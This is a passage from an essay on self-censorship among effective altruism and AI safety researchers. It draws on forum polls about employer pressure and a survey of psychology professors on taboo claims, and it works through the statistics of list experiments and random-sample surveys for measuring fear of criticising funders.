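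Other people stayed silent for reasons unrelated to fear. Two forum users had earlier collected stories from acquaintances who wanted to post but didn't. One acquaintance, a grantmaker, worried that very large projects would draw talented people away from smaller, more efficient ones, but had no time to write about it. Readers miss out on informed criticism like this, and a promise of protection wouldn't have produced it. A professor pointed out in the comments that a 9,000-word forum post does nothing for an academic career, while publishing the same text in a journal helps a lot.

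Lack of time and fear are harder to separate as reasons for not posting when a mistake could damage someone's reputation. In reply to Pinsent, one commenter described senior people who lack the time to write to the forum's standard "without risking reputation", and so hold their discussions in email threads, shared documents and private chat groups. Someone criticising a funder has reason to check every sentence twice, which makes the post take longer, so they may truthfully say they never found the time to write it. A poll could separate the two reasons by asking people whether they would have written the post if it could not have affected their work or funding, but none of these polls asked this.

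### Pressure from employers

A more specific poll began with a researcher's complaint that managers at their employer, Rethink Priorities, had told them off for an email to Open Philanthropy. The email said that wild animal welfare wasn't a very promising cause and that effective altruists shouldn't fund many researchers to work on it. If this account is right, the researcher was frank with the funder and got into trouble with their employer. Rethink Priorities' co-chief executive publicly explained its policy on sharing controversial information.

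Early in 2024 another forum user set up a form to find out how common this was. It asked people how much pressure they felt against publicly expressing views that differed from those of their manager or organisation. Respondents could also give their name, manager and employer, but every question was optional. By mid-February there were 12 answers:

| Pressure felt | Answers | Jobs or employers mentioned |
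|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 80,000 Hours |
| Mild | 2 | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters; Charity Entrepreneurship |
| Moderate | 2 | A software company; public service in a conservative US state |
| Significant | 1 | – |
| Extreme | 5 | British civil service; a lawyer outside EA; a retail call centre |

The most common answer was "extreme", but three of the five people who chose it described jobs outside effective altruism, and the other two gave no details. The civil servant had accepted limits on public comment as part of the job. All three respondents who named an EA organisation reported mild pressure or none. This is slightly reassuring about those organisations, but someone under heavy pressure would have good reason not to name their employer on a public spreadsheet.

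The form's creator was one of the two people who reported mild pressure. He worked as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to prevent famine after catastrophes such as nuclear war. He had written publicly about reasons nuclear winter might be less dangerous, and about possible downsides of preventing starvation. He sensed that his manager would have preferred him not to, but he renewed his contract without trouble. He also guessed that a typical forum user with the same opinions would have kept quiet, partly because he cared more about openness than most people do.

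Employees can also have reasons other than fear of punishment for staying anonymous. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed people who had impressive careers for its series *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020). In the introduction, it explained that some successful people don't want readers to mistake their personal opinions for their organisation's official position. It had found that such people withheld their names on mundane subjects as well as sensitive ones.

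### What psychology professors keep to themselves

Researchers have studied self-censorship more carefully in universities. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. They then invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 American universities to take an anonymous survey in late 2021, and 470 answered at least some of it.

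The professors were asked about ten claims that the interviewees had suggested, including that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution, that transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence, that academia discriminates against Black people, and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. For each claim, they rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting such as a conference.

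Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten claims. For each claim, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Believers were more reluctant to speak than doubters on every claim except the one about discrimination against Black people in academia, where doubters were more reluctant.

This pattern can distort what people think their colleagues believe. Suppose half of a department believes a claim and half rejects it, but the believers speak up half as often. Then only a third of the opinions voiced will favour the claim. Members could argue about it openly every week and still misjudge how opinion was divided.

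Clark and colleagues also asked what the professors feared if they shared their beliefs openly, and how far they would support punishing a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for race or gender differences in success. The averages below are on scales from 0 to 100:

| Consequence | Felt risk to oneself | Support for doing it to such a scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
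| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Pejorative labels | 53 | 10 |
| Being fired | 18 | 6 |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how exaggerated the fear was. Even a few hostile people can make a fear realistic. If only 5 percent of 200 colleagues would join a campaign against someone, that is still ten people. But the professors may have overestimated how many of their peers wanted to punish anyone. On average, they had a good deal of contempt for colleagues who petition to retract papers on moral grounds.

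Tenured professors, who are very hard to fire, self-censored about as much as untenured ones, scoring 40.0 on a combined measure compared with 40.6. The two groups were also about equally afraid of every consequence, including being fired. Clark and colleagues suggested that tenure doesn't prevent what professors fear most, which is ostracism, name-calling and attacks online. Tenured professors have also spent longer building a reputation and may have more of it to lose.

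The comparison between tenured and untenured professors is some evidence against the idea that people speak freely once their income is safe. If AI safety researchers mostly fear their friends' disapproval, then longer grants or a second large funder won't help them much. But tenured and untenured professors differ in age and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what tenure would do for any one person. The professors also mainly feared social consequences, whereas a grantee who criticises a funder often worries about money, and a guaranteed salary might well help with that.

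Only about 10 percent of the invited professors answered the survey. They resembled the wider group in rank, age, gender and politics, but they may have been unusually bold or unusually annoyed about taboos. The survey also measured only how reluctant they were to speak, and a reluctant person may speak anyway.

Punishment seems to be much rarer than fear of it. About 60 percent of the professors saw at least some risk of being fired for sharing their beliefs. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a separate national survey in which 4 to 11 percent of American faculty had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over their teaching or research. Some professors may worry needlessly, but punishment would also be rare if those who expected it kept quiet.

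### Counting the people who would not admit it

Some people may not answer honestly even in an anonymous survey, especially in a field so small that a job title and a city can identify them. A list experiment gets around this by letting people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer to anyone.

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 600 participants into two groups of 300. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I work mostly from home" and "I went to a conference this year". Each person reports only how many of the four are true of them. The second group does the same with those four statements and a fifth: "In the past year I dropped a criticism of a funder because I was afraid of losing money or work." If someone in this group answers "two", the researcher can't tell whether the fifth statement is true of them, since any two of the five could be.

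If the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.1, the researcher estimates that the fifth statement is true of 30 percent of people. Random assignment should make the groups roughly alike on the four harmless statements, so the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth, apart from chance. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the others. The researcher also has to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true or all false of the same person, because a total of five would reveal that the fifth statement is true of that person.

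The drawback is that the harmless statements add a lot of noise. If the totals in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent level is:

1.96 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.16

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 46 percent. If the researcher had asked all 600 people directly and 30 percent had said yes, the margin of error would have been less than 4 points, but the figure would have been too low if frightened people had lied.

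This is a serious problem for a small field. Six hundred people is about the size of the forum's whole 2023 survey, which covered every cause in effective altruism. If only 200 AI safety grantees took part, the margin of error would grow to 28 points, and an estimate of 30 percent would be compatible with anything from 2 to 58 percent. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people. If a study compared 300 grantees with 300 independent researchers, the groups would have to differ by more than about 32 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Choosing harmless statements whose totals vary half as much from person to person could roughly halve these margins, but even then a list experiment could detect only very widespread fear.

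Asking a random sample directly would probably be more useful. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants, so an outside researcher could draw 200 grantees at random from the list and ask each of them, in confidence, whether they had dropped a criticism out of fear. If 140 replied and 42 said yes, the rate among respondents would be 30 percent. The rate for the whole sample would be between 21 percent, if none of the other 60 had dropped a criticism, and 51 percent, if all of them had. That range is wide and depends on honest answers, but nobody can calculate even a range like that from 20 volunteers who saw a link on a forum.
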